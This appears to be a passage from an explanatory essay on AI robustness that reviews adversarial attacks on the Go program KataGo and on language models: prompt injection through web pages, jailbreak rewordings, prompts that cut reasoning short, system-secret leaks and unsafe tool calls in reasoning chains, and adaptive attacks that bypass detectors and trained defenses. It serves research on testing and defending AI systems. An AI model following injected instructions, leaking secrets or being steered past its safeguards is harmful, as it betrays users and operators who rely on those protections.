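With any practical amount of search, nearly all lines of play stop at unfinished positions, which the program has to score with its value head. If the value head misevaluates a ring of stones that is still on the board in every position the search reaches, a longer search only averages more evaluations with the same error. The search can reveal the error when some line of play continues past the capture, because the ring's stones are then off the board and the network can evaluate the remaining position normally.

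Finding a single losing position barely changes the search's estimate of a move. Suppose the search has examined 999 positions after a careless move, and the value head gave KataGo a 99 percent chance of winning in each. In the next position, the ring has been captured and KataGo is certain to lose. The average drops only to about 98.9 percent, so the careless move still looks excellent. Later playouts will follow the losing line more often, because the search is designed to favor the opponent's best replies. The average will eventually fall a long way, but only if enough playouts remain.

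Finding the capture at all can take far longer. KataGo's search rule gives only a small bonus to moves to which the policy head gives a low probability. Suppose the attacker's key move has a probability of 0.001 and looks 0.2 worse for the attacker than the best alternative. Its bonus after N playouts is 1.1 × 0.001 × √N, so the search doesn't try the move until the bonus exceeds 0.2, after about 33,000 playouts.

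Now suppose the capture requires two such moves, with an obvious reply in between. The second key move gets its first playout only after about 33,000 playouts have gone through the first. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so out of N playouts, only about 0.0055 × √N go through the first key move. Reaching 33,000 therefore takes about 36 trillion playouts in total. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a trap that is only slightly deeper can require more playouts than any practical search could run.

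### What happened when KataGo searched more

The table gives win rates for several attacks on KataGo and related systems. The "retrained KataGo" is a network that Tseng and colleagues trained defensively for nine rounds, each against the latest attacker.

| Attack | Victim | Attacker's win rate, by the victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Premature pass | KataGo, 2022 | 100% at 1; 88% at 8; 8% at 16 |
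| Original cyclic attack | KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096; 82% at 1 million; 72% at 10 million |
| Cyclic, leaving many stones open to capture | Retrained KataGo | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Cyclic, starting with several passes | Retrained KataGo | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Cyclic, with a very small group inside the ring | Retrained KataGo | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Cyclic, with nearly the same inner shape every time | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
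| Cyclic, with a large oblong ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

Search easily defeats the premature pass because it has to look only two moves ahead to find a certain loss. Once KataGo passes, the opponent can end the game by passing too, and the program then scores the board exactly. The figures for 8 and 16 visits come from a version of the attacker that simulates KataGo's search. The version that needs less compute, which assumes that KataGo doesn't search, won only 15 percent of its games at 8 visits.

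Search protects KataGo much less against the original cyclic attack. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and uses more than 16,000 times as many visits as its opponent, yet it lost 36 of 50 games. Its win rate was 28 percent, up from less than 3 percent with less search. The attack won 82 percent of games at the second-largest budget and 72 percent at the largest, but this difference could be chance, because Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each.

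Some of the improvement came from the attacker's mistakes. At 1 million visits the adversary lost nine games, and in five of them it had trapped the ring and reached a winning position but then let KataGo escape. When Wang and colleagues let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move in all of them, in two cases after simulating only 10 visits. A better attacker would therefore probably have won more than 82 percent of its games.

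Win rates also don't show whether a program judges rings better or just builds fewer of them. To test judgement directly, Wang and colleagues' Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and ran longer searches from there. The search ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. This is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings.

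However, those games were against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final version had trained against victims with up to 131,072. The team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to this version with 1 million visits, and had KataGo search each position with 1 billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These were hard cases, because KataGo would have avoided any trap it could detect with a million visits. But a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments.

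The adversary seems to have learned to set traps that take deeper search to detect. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the adversary captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins from the earlier games, against a victim with less search, the average was 6.4 moves. If KataGo's developers had tested only the earlier adversary, they might have concluded that half a million visits nearly solved the problem.

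The same warning applies to the retrained KataGo. With 4,096 visits, it beat two of its attackers almost every time but lost 59 percent of its games to a third attacker. With 65,536 visits, it still lost 42 percent of its games to that third attacker. Search protected it against particular attacks but did not remove the weakness that all three exploited.

Tseng and colleagues can't fully explain why some attacks fade and others persist. In their experiments on the retrained network, no attacker trained against more than 512 visits, so the persistent one had not trained against more search than the others. It did have much more training. They also suspect that luck and the starting point of training matter a great deal. The attack that leaves stones open to capture ends with an unusually shallow blunder, in which the victim connects some stones and loses the whole ring on the next move. That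 may be why a few thousand visits usually stop it.

They propose a useful measure called inference-compute robustness. It compares how quickly a program's win rate rises with more search against an attacker and against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The retrained program and related programs do badly on this measure. They need more search to start winning against the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves, even though amateurs can deal with the attacks.

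Search therefore works well against mistakes when a few plausible moves lead to the end of the game or to a position that the network evaluates correctly. It helps little when the network misevaluates every position along the way and also assigns low probability to the moves that would reveal the danger.

### OpenAI's experiments with longer reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a longer chain makes two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. The researchers asked only for more reasoning, and did not train the models against the attacks or warn them what to expect.

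Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model answered a factual question using a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word. This is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model is supposed to treat only as information.

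Some attacks filled the marked block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model proposed an attack, was shown the target's response and tried again, up to 25 times. The researchers also tried a more powerful attack that ordinary users could not carry out, because it required access to the target model's internals. They replaced words in the input with strings of numbers, which they optimised step by step to produce the wrong answer.

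On the mathematics tasks, the success rate of the many-examples attack fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, however many examples the attacker supplied. The rate sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model that reasoned very little could not work out what the attacker wanted. The success rate of the web-page attacks also fell to zero in most settings. Longer reasoning helped against the optimised attack on nearly every task, but attackers who could insert enough of the artificial inputs that this attack uses still often succeeded.

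The results were worse on requests for harmful information, where an attacking model could usually find a successful rewording within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Much of the information also had legitimate uses, so once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, answering might not violate OpenAI's policy. The automatic grader still counted these answers as failures. They compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law but can't supply a rule that the law leaves out. This explanation is a reasonable defence of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't help a company that needs to prevent the harm.

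Images were another exception. The researchers used pictures that someone else had altered to fool Google's Bard rather than OpenAI's model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a later paper by McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), reports that the attack succeeded 46 percent of the time at first and 39 percent of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36 percent of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore roughly doubled the work for a determined person, which is useful but doesn't come close to stopping attacks.

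Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, which made it easier to fool, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A system can watch for suspiciously short reasoning, but attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest chains than in a typical case, at all but the lowest reasoning setting. Some of those chains had become stuck in unproductive loops. A long chain therefore doesn't guarantee a careful answer, though the extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, since difficult cases could produce both long chains and failures.

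### When the reasoning itself is exposed

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, studied the same question with 12 openly available reasoning models. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly. If a model reached its limit, they cut it off and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

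When only the final answer counted, more reasoning helped or did no harm. The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of injected instructions at the shortest reasoning limit and about 75 percent at the longest. Its success rate at keeping a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60 to 80 percent. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, much as OpenAI had found.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the answer. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt-injection cases in which the reasoning contained nothing malicious fell from about 90 percent to under 20 percent as the reasoning limit rose. Its score in the tests with secrets fell by roughly 60 percent.

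Some of this follows from simple arithmetic. If every token carries at least a small risk p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The chance can never fall as a given chain gets longer, because a later token can't undo an earlier leak.

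How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is lost as soon as it appears in text the attacker can read. But an injected instruction usually does no harm if the model considers it and then gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues accept that this makes their prompt-injection result less worrying. The fall from 90 to 20 percent does not show that resistance to manipulation fell.

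Hiding the reasoning doesn't entirely remove the problem. Some models can call outside tools while they reason, such as to send a message or look something up, and a harmful call takes effect before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they could make such calls. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which one model, Phi-4-reason, avoided unsafe calls fell from 100 to about 87 percent. The tools weren't real, so this is weak evidence about products with real tools. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public contest, people got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

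### A proposed condition for when reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues write that longer reasoning can protect a model only if the model can tell instructions from data, a policy covers the case, and the model knows that policy. Their results concern only the next step, applying the policy to an unfamiliar input. McDonald and colleagues (ICLR 2026) add that a model can't apply the policy if the attack has already corrupted its understanding of the input. They hypothesize that extra reasoning helps more when the training data contained things resembling the components of the attacked input.

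They tested it by comparing three similar models that read both images and text but had different amounts of adversarial training (training on attacked examples). In one experiment, each model had to describe a photograph with an insulting message printed on it. An attacker with full access to the model made small changes to the picture to make the model repeat the insult. Some prompts also included an instruction to describe only the non-text parts of the image.

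The researchers measured resistance by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult. After 300 steps of the attack, the loss for the model with the most adversarial training was 21.1 with the warning and 12.4 without it. The warning made almost no difference for the model with an intermediate amount of adversarial training, where the loss was 7.2 with it and 7.0 without. For the model with no adversarial training, the attack succeeded completely with the warning, while the loss was 2.0 without it. Each condition had only two runs, so the apparent harm to the weakest model may be noise, but the large gain for the strongest one is harder to explain that way.

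A second experiment tested longer reasoning directly. More reasoning did little to help InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the altered pictures that had fooled OpenAI's model. McDonald and colleagues then retrained only the part of InternVL that processes images to resist such alterations. After that, the same extra reasoning helped a good deal. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model's reasoning contained 28 mentions of the snout, compared with four in the original model's. The original model concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

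This looks very much like KataGo's failure. The original model reasoned at length from a misreading of the picture, and KataGo searches at length from a misjudgement of the ring. In both cases, extra computation helps only if the underlying network is already at least partly right. But the hypothesis is less precise than it sounds, because it gives no independent way to measure how well training data "reflects" an attack, so anybody can explain a failure afterwards by saying the training data did not cover it.

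All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today. The explanations for why longer reasoning helped in some cases but not in others are more likely to still apply.

### How far written reasoning resembles tree search

Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's search as a substantial form of simulation and self-reflection, and mention language-model methods that explore alternatives or criticise a draft. The comparison is partly fair, because search and written reasoning both use one network repeatedly. An error that the network makes consistently can therefore persist however many times the network is used.

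Tree search has access to exact rules. KataGo's program determines which moves are legal, removes captured stones and scores finished games without consulting the neural network. If the search reaches the capture of a ring of stones, the program therefore registers the capture correctly, whatever the network predicted. A language model reasoning in text usually has no such exact check and must judge for itself whether each step it produces is correct. In some work it can get an exact check by running a program or submitting a proof to a proof checker, but no such check can establish whether an email is trying to manipulate the model that reads it.

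Written reasoning is more powerful than search in another way, because it lets a language model switch to a different method. More search applies KataGo's value head to more positions but can't change how the value head evaluates them. A language model could, for example, count a ring's liberties one at a time and keep a list of those already counted, which is the bookkeeping that KataGo's network seems to lack. Zaremba and colleagues print a chain of reasoning in which a model, given a multiplication problem, first considers obeying repeated demands to answer 42. It then identifies the demands as part of the block it should ignore and multiplies correctly.

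Attackers also have more influence over a language model's written reasoning than over a Go program's search. A Go opponent can affect the search only by placing stones, but a language model reads the attacker's text as it reasons, and that text can shorten the reasoning or misdirect it.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the attacks on reasoning models took much less effort than the attack on KataGo. The cyclic adversary played about a million games, many against KataGo with heavy search, before it could reliably beat the program with search. OpenAI's attacking model had 25 attempts, and Wu and colleagues used fairly simple attacks not tailored to the models' reasoning. An attacker with 25 games against KataGo would almost certainly not have found the cyclic attack. The attack in OpenAI's study that most resembled the Go attack optimised its inputs over many steps, and it was among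 the hardest for longer reasoning to stop.

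## What games can and cannot test about robustness

Researchers put much more effort into attacking KataGo than into attacking the reasoning models, partly because attacks in Go are easy to run and score. A program can play a million games without human help, and the rules determine who won each one. But in OpenAI's tests with harmful requests, people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer broke the policy.

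Tseng and colleagues also expected Go to be one of the easiest settings in which to make an AI system robust. Go programs already play far better than people, so a general lack of skill can't explain their failures. The attacker can only place stones or pass. Ordinary training already sets the program against an opponent trying to win. A perfect player would be both the strongest and the most robust, whereas some research on image classifiers suggests that making them robust lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures. The defenders also knew of a specific attack to defend against first, the cyclic attack, which people can explain to a novice.

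Wang and colleagues chose KataGo for similar reasons. In 2023 they contrasted it with language models, which were still worse than people at many tasks. Language models have since improved enough to weaken this contrast, but Go's other advantages remain.

### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

Some winning line almost certainly exists against any Go program, so a useful measure has to capture how hard it is to find. Tseng and colleagues propose training-compute robustness. Take a program π that uses a fixed amount of computation I per move, and choose a level p between 0 and 1. Then

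T(π, p) = the least training compute that produces an adversary which beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games, using no more than I per move

At p = 0.1, for example, the adversary has to win 90 percent of its games. The limit on I stops it from winning just by searching more than its victim. Dividing T by the compute used to train π gives a relative figure, which makes programs of different sizes easier to compare.

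Nobody can calculate T exactly, because that would mean trying every possible way to train an adversary. A successful attack gives an upper bound. At the 50 percent level, the amount of training used to produce π is also an upper bound, because a program wins half its games against an equal copy. The relative figure at that level therefore can't exceed 1. If the attacker already has the program's weights, copying them requires no training, and T falls to zero at that level. The measure therefore means little without a statement of the attacker's access.

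A failed attack gives no lower bound on a system's robustness, and it can easily make the system seem safer than it is. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defenses for reinforcement learning agents. Each defense faced the same 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 percent, about 22 attackers, were largely different for each defense. Someone who reused settings tuned against one defense to attack another would probably overestimate how safe the second one was.

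A program that takes little compute to attack can still have good inference-compute robustness, meaning that its win rate rises quickly as it searches more. This was true of the retrained KataGo against the attacker that leaves stones open to capture. Whether such an attacker matters in practice depends on how much search the program's users can run. A program's overall inference-compute robustness is its robustness to the attacker against which extra search helps least.

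### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers wrote their first ring positions by hand, and from December 2022 they used them to begin 0.08 percent of self-play games. They added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring. The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the old adversary further against the defended network, and its win rate recovered from 0 to 92 percent. The adversary used only a slight variant of its old strategy, and the extra training took 8 percent of the compute used for the defense. The 92 percent presumably applies to a modest search budget, since the win rate at 4,096 visits was 65 percent.

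In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May another adversary was beating the updated network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Training it took 3,671 days on a V100 processor, but 3,378 of those went into the earlier adversary it started from, so the last step took only 293. KataGo's own training between December and May took about 8,000 such days, but most of that was ordinary self-play to make the program stronger, so the defense itself took far less. Still, someone who already has a working attack can adapt it to a new version with fairly little computation.

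Training on ring positions could not have protected KataGo from the gift attack, in which it gives away two stones and the repetition rule then stops it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, Wu explained that KataGo makes this mistake because the choice of repetition rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where the gift is harmless. When Wu changed the repetition rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The network received the rule as an input but had not learned that it mattered there.

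### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues tried to exhaust the possible attacks by alternating between training a victim and training an adversary. In each round, the victim played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new victim until it won most of its games at a set search budget or reached a limit on compute.

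With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training on. Victims with enough search also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. But they rarely reached a 100 percent win rate, even against opponents that play Go very badly.

A separate adversary gave the final victim a harder test. It started from an early snapshot of the original adversary that had not yet learned to make rings, and trained only against the final victim. It still learned a ring attack and won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5 percent as much training compute as the victim.

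The 5 percent figure counts KataGo's original training in the victim's total. The nine rounds of retraining added about 6,600 processor-days, and the attack used about a fifth as much compute as that. The attack's win rate fell to 4 percent at 4,096 visits, where its training stopped making progress. Retraining therefore gave real protection against this attacker, but only with heavy search.

The table shows the computation used to train each attacker, in days on a V100 processor, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from. Tseng and colleagues' estimate of the computation used to train the 2022 network is higher than Wang and colleagues', so the original attack comes to 10 percent of that computation here instead of 14 percent.

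| Victim | Victim's training | Attacker's training | Attacker's share | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| Retrained KataGo, last adversary of the nine rounds | 28,296 | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |
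| Retrained KataGo, separate adversary | 28,296 | 1,401 | 5% | 4% |

At this search budget, the defenses raised the compute needed for an attack that usually wins to about 1.7 to 3.3 times the original amount. This helps, but it would not deter anyone with enough compute for the original attack. These figures are upper bounds, because a better attacker might have needed less.

The retrained network also became weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat it in 66 percent of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted in advance that retraining might cause some loss of strength. Perfect play would involve no trade-off between robustness and ordinary strength, but a network of limited size and training can evidently face one.

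### Why new attacks kept working

Stopping a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the victims to beat them. New attacks kept working because each round trained the victim on only a small part of the problem.

Wu explains why the problem is so large. Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, the kind of eye it has, the liberties of every group involved, and whether the group inside is alive, among other features. Even ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 kinds of position. An adversary that finds one kind KataGo misjudges has little need to find another. Wu expects any particular adversary to find one or two flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and miss the many others.

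Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage. The 18-to-1 ratio could support the opposite view, since a defender uses far fewer resources than an attacker in each round. But this helps only a defender who can tolerate a few losses, and so can let attackers do the searching and then train on their games. A defender who can't tolerate even one loss has to find the attacks in advance, which takes the resources of both sides and would probably still miss some.

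Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. That would require much more efficient ways to find varied attacks.

### KataGo since mid-2024

Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against a KataGo network released after May 2024. Most of the evidence about newer networks is statements by people close to the program.

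In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the research problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and the right surrounding groups will still fool the network.

The interview also describes how well KataGo can learn one rare position, a famous problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection. In it, the opponent could immediately capture a string of more than a dozen stones but mustn't do so yet. The ordinary network was hopeless at this problem. Wu trained a version from that exact position for a week, and about halfway through, it began finding strong moves missing from the human analysis that Wu had seen. This is much like defending against a fixed attack, because the training could concentrate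 on that one position.

The Go teacher Nate Morse is less worried about the remaining weaknesses. In an interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, from about August 2026, Morse says that the ring trick no longer works against KataGo. Morse believes that many other exploitable patterns exist, but that most are probably harder for people to understand. Morse also expects that any such pattern would soon stop working because developers would train the program on it. Users already report misjudged positions for this training in an online chat group.

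Morse gives no test games, but the claim about the original trick matches Wu's description and the known changes to the training. That makes it more credible as evidence about KataGo than Ke Jie's livestream remarks from the same month, which named no current program.

The networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 had all trained on ring positions, but an adversary with further training later learned to beat each of them. The lack of a published attack since then is therefore only weak evidence that the newer networks are secure.

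### Whether other domains are harder

Tseng and colleagues argue that if people can't make strongly superhuman programs robust in a game as self-contained as Go, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. This argument holds only if Go is at least as easy as those applications in the respects that affect robustness.

In several respects, a Go AI is clearly easier to defend than many AI systems used outside games. Go has an exact goal, and the defenders could generate as many correctly scored games as they could pay for. They also knew what the attack looked like. A company that wants its AI system to resist manipulation by email often has no exact test of success and may not know what the next attack will look like.

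Go gives attackers more options than is sometimes claimed. An attacker who makes 150 moves with about 250 choices each has around 10^360 possible sequences, roughly the number of possible 77-token texts for a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary. Go is narrow in that every input is a board position of a familiar kind, but the defenders still could not have checked every attack.

In Go, the defender also lacks several protections that are normal elsewhere. A program has to move or pass on every turn, so it can't decline a suspicious position. It can't pause to ask a person, nobody outside the game may step in, and the developers can't repair the program before the game ends. A company that uses AI to approve payments could have all of these protections.

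Refusing and asking for help both require the system to detect that something is wrong. KataGo was usually more than 99 percent confident until just before it lost the ring, so it probably would not have asked for help. An outside monitor would have had a better chance. A short conventional program can count a group's liberties exactly and raise an alarm when a large group is running out of them, which would catch many ring attacks but not the gift attack. However, a monitor adds little if it has the same weaknesses as the system it checks.

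Go's scoring can also make a system look less reliable than it would be in other work. Suppose a program blunders on 0.5 percent of its moves and every blunder loses the game. Over 150 moves, it would lose about 53 percent of its games. A system that made the same share of mistakes on separate payments of equal size would lose about 0.5 percent of the money. This objection applies better to the gift attack, which depends on a blind spot of only two or three moves, than to the ring attack. In the game that Wang and colleagues' expert analyzed, KataGo could have saved its ring on many turns and failed each time.

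These objections weaken the general conclusion. The Go results are good evidence that making the system itself robust will be at least as hard in many other domains as in Go, but much weaker evidence about the robustness of a whole organization that can monitor the system, limit what it does and repair it.

### What games leave out

In a win-or-lose game, whatever hurts the victim helps the attacker, so a win for a weak attacker points to a real flaw in the victim. When the players' interests partly coincide, an attacker can ruin the result for everyone. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from a coin-collecting game. An ordinary adversarial policy learned to collect no coins, and every victim scored zero, however well it had been trained, so the scores didn't measure the victims' judgment. The paper's method trains attackers that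 don't sabotage the game this way, and these attackers did find weaknesses in some victims. A fair test of a negotiating system would need a similar restriction, since even a perfect negotiator gets nothing from someone who refuses every deal.

Attackers outside games often can't query their target at will. The original cyclic adversary played about a million games. At 100 games a day against an online service, that would take more than 27 years, and the service's operators would have plenty of time to notice. A limit on queries protects much less if, as with FineArt, attackers can practice on a similar system they run themselves.

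The specific numbers from Go are unlikely to carry over to other AI systems. Both the compute needed for an attack, at 5 or 10 percent of what the victim's training used, and the 18-to-1 ratio between attack and defense depend on KataGo's network, its search and the method used to train the adversaries. The advantage could also shift between attackers and defenders in settings where defenders can monitor queries and make repairs quickly.

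The failure of defenses against adaptive attackers is more likely to occur in other systems, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Go. Training on known attacks gives a system no direct practice against other attacks. The overlap test with 432 attackers also suggests that a fixed set of attacks is a poor test in other reinforcement learning tasks. A developer who reports that a new system blocks every known attack has shown about as much as KataGo's developers had by December 2023, when the original adversary could no longer win a game.

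## Whether language models become harder to exploit as they improve

KataGo grew stronger at ordinary Go between 2022 and 2024, yet researchers kept finding adversaries that could beat the latest version. Language models have improved across a much wider range of tasks, so they are a separate test of whether weaknesses fade as systems become more capable. In the 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast capability and robustness rise as models grow.

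### Three possible slopes

Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on a set of tasks, but only 40 when under attack. Each tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points to its ordinary score. The table shows its scores after two such increases, for three rates at which robustness might improve.

| Robustness gained per tenfold increase | Ordinary score | Score under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
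| 5 points | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 points | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 15 points | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The gap was 20 points at the start. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap widens, and people will trust models with more and more work that an attacker can still disrupt. If both improve at the same rate, the gap stays at 20 points. If robustness improves faster, the gap closes after four increases, and developers might solve the problem just by building larger models.

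FAR.AI was fairly pessimistic in its essay. Its subjective guesses were a 20 percent chance of solving robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45 percent chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance of never solving it. FAR.AI also acknowledged that greater capability often improves robustness.

A model's measured robustness also depends on who is attacking it. The essay says it would be surprising if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but quite plausible that newer attacks would. Robustness can therefore rise steeply against a fixed attack while hardly rising against attackers who also improve.

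### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They turned most of the models into classifiers for simple jobs, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacks added a short string to a text that the model had classified correctly and succeeded if the model's answer changed, which makes success almost as easy to score as it is in Go.

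Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the main attack beat the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20 percent of the time. But on spam, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than a 124-million-parameter one. The spam result is hard to fit into FAR.AI's scheme because even the smallest model was right about 98 percent of the time without an attack. Larger models could gain almost no accuracy, so there was little improvement in capability to compare with the change in robustness.

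Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 of the altered texts to a pool of training examples. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Larger models reached a given level of robustness with fewer examples but needed more computation overall, because they use more to process each example.

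Larger models also coped better with a small change in the attack. The attacks used in training put their string at the end of the text. When the string came slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones benefited less from their training. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. KataGo's defenses failed in much the same way when an adversary switched to larger rings.

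Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' spending. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. Their results roughly follow

A = k × D^s

where s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would gain ground. But the whole curve moved in the defender's favor as models grew. If that continued, a large enough model would eventually cost more to attack than to defend.

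That is a long extrapolation from fairly small models. The comparison also favors attackers less than it seems to, because a defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these tests had to optimize a new string for every text.

In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*, Gleave, a co-author of the study, said that bigger models are more robust but that robustness improves much more slowly than capability. If so, the gap between the two widens as models grow. The published results are slightly less favorable, since increasing size without adversarial training sometimes did not improve robustness.

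*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation attackers need to jailbreak chat models, which means finding inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. An attack that relies on access to the model's internals needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50 percent success rate against a 7-billion-parameter model as against a half-billion-parameter one. Most of that increase arises because the attack has to run the model many times at each step, and the larger model is 14 times the size.

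Ready-made disguises for a harmful request were only 2.8 times as expensive to use against the larger model as against the smaller one. Within ten attempts, they worked for 94 percent of requests to the larger model, compared with 99 percent for the smaller one. Attackers can choose this cheaper method, so the twentyfold increase in the cost of the other method protects the larger model very little.

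More training can make a model easier to jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive versions of Tulu 3. The disguises worked for 50 percent of requests after the model had learned from example answers, and for 90 percent after two further stages of training meant to improve its answers. Safety training had mixed effects on another model, Qwen3-4B. The success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewords the request fell from 98 to 75 percent, but that of the attack on the model's internals rose from 36 to 67 percent.

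*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) relates jailbreak success to the difference in capability between attacker and target. It measures capability by the log-odds of a correct answer on a general benchmark, and predicts that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve. Attackers who use language models may not fall behind, because their models improve too. If the target's score rises from 80 to 90 percent, an attacking model that scored 70 percent only has to reach 84 percent to keep the same difference in log-odds. The cyclic adversary is a reason not to rely too heavily on this relationship, because it beat a far better player by training against it.

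### Defenses against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defense on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can be misleading. The researchers attacked 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defense and used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

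| Type of defense | How it should work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Text in the prompt keeps the model on its intended task or tells it to refuse | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns to ignore or refuse them | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | A separate program screens what the model reads or writes | 71% to above 90% |
| Hidden checks | The system runs a test that the attacker doesn't know about | 76% against one of them, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

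One model trained to resist prompt injections failed 2 percent of the time on a standard set of attacks but 96 percent of the time against an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks also bypassed detectors more than 90 percent of the time, including Google's Model Armor, which was used to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures don't measure how hard an attack would be in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computation to find out whether each defense could be broken at all. Attackers targeting detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service could hide. The researchers mostly tested one defense at a time, whereas companies usually combine several.

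People did even better than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who often had only limited feedback from the system. At least one participant succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The human result reflects the whole group's attempts rather than one person's, but a public chatbot has many more than 500 users.

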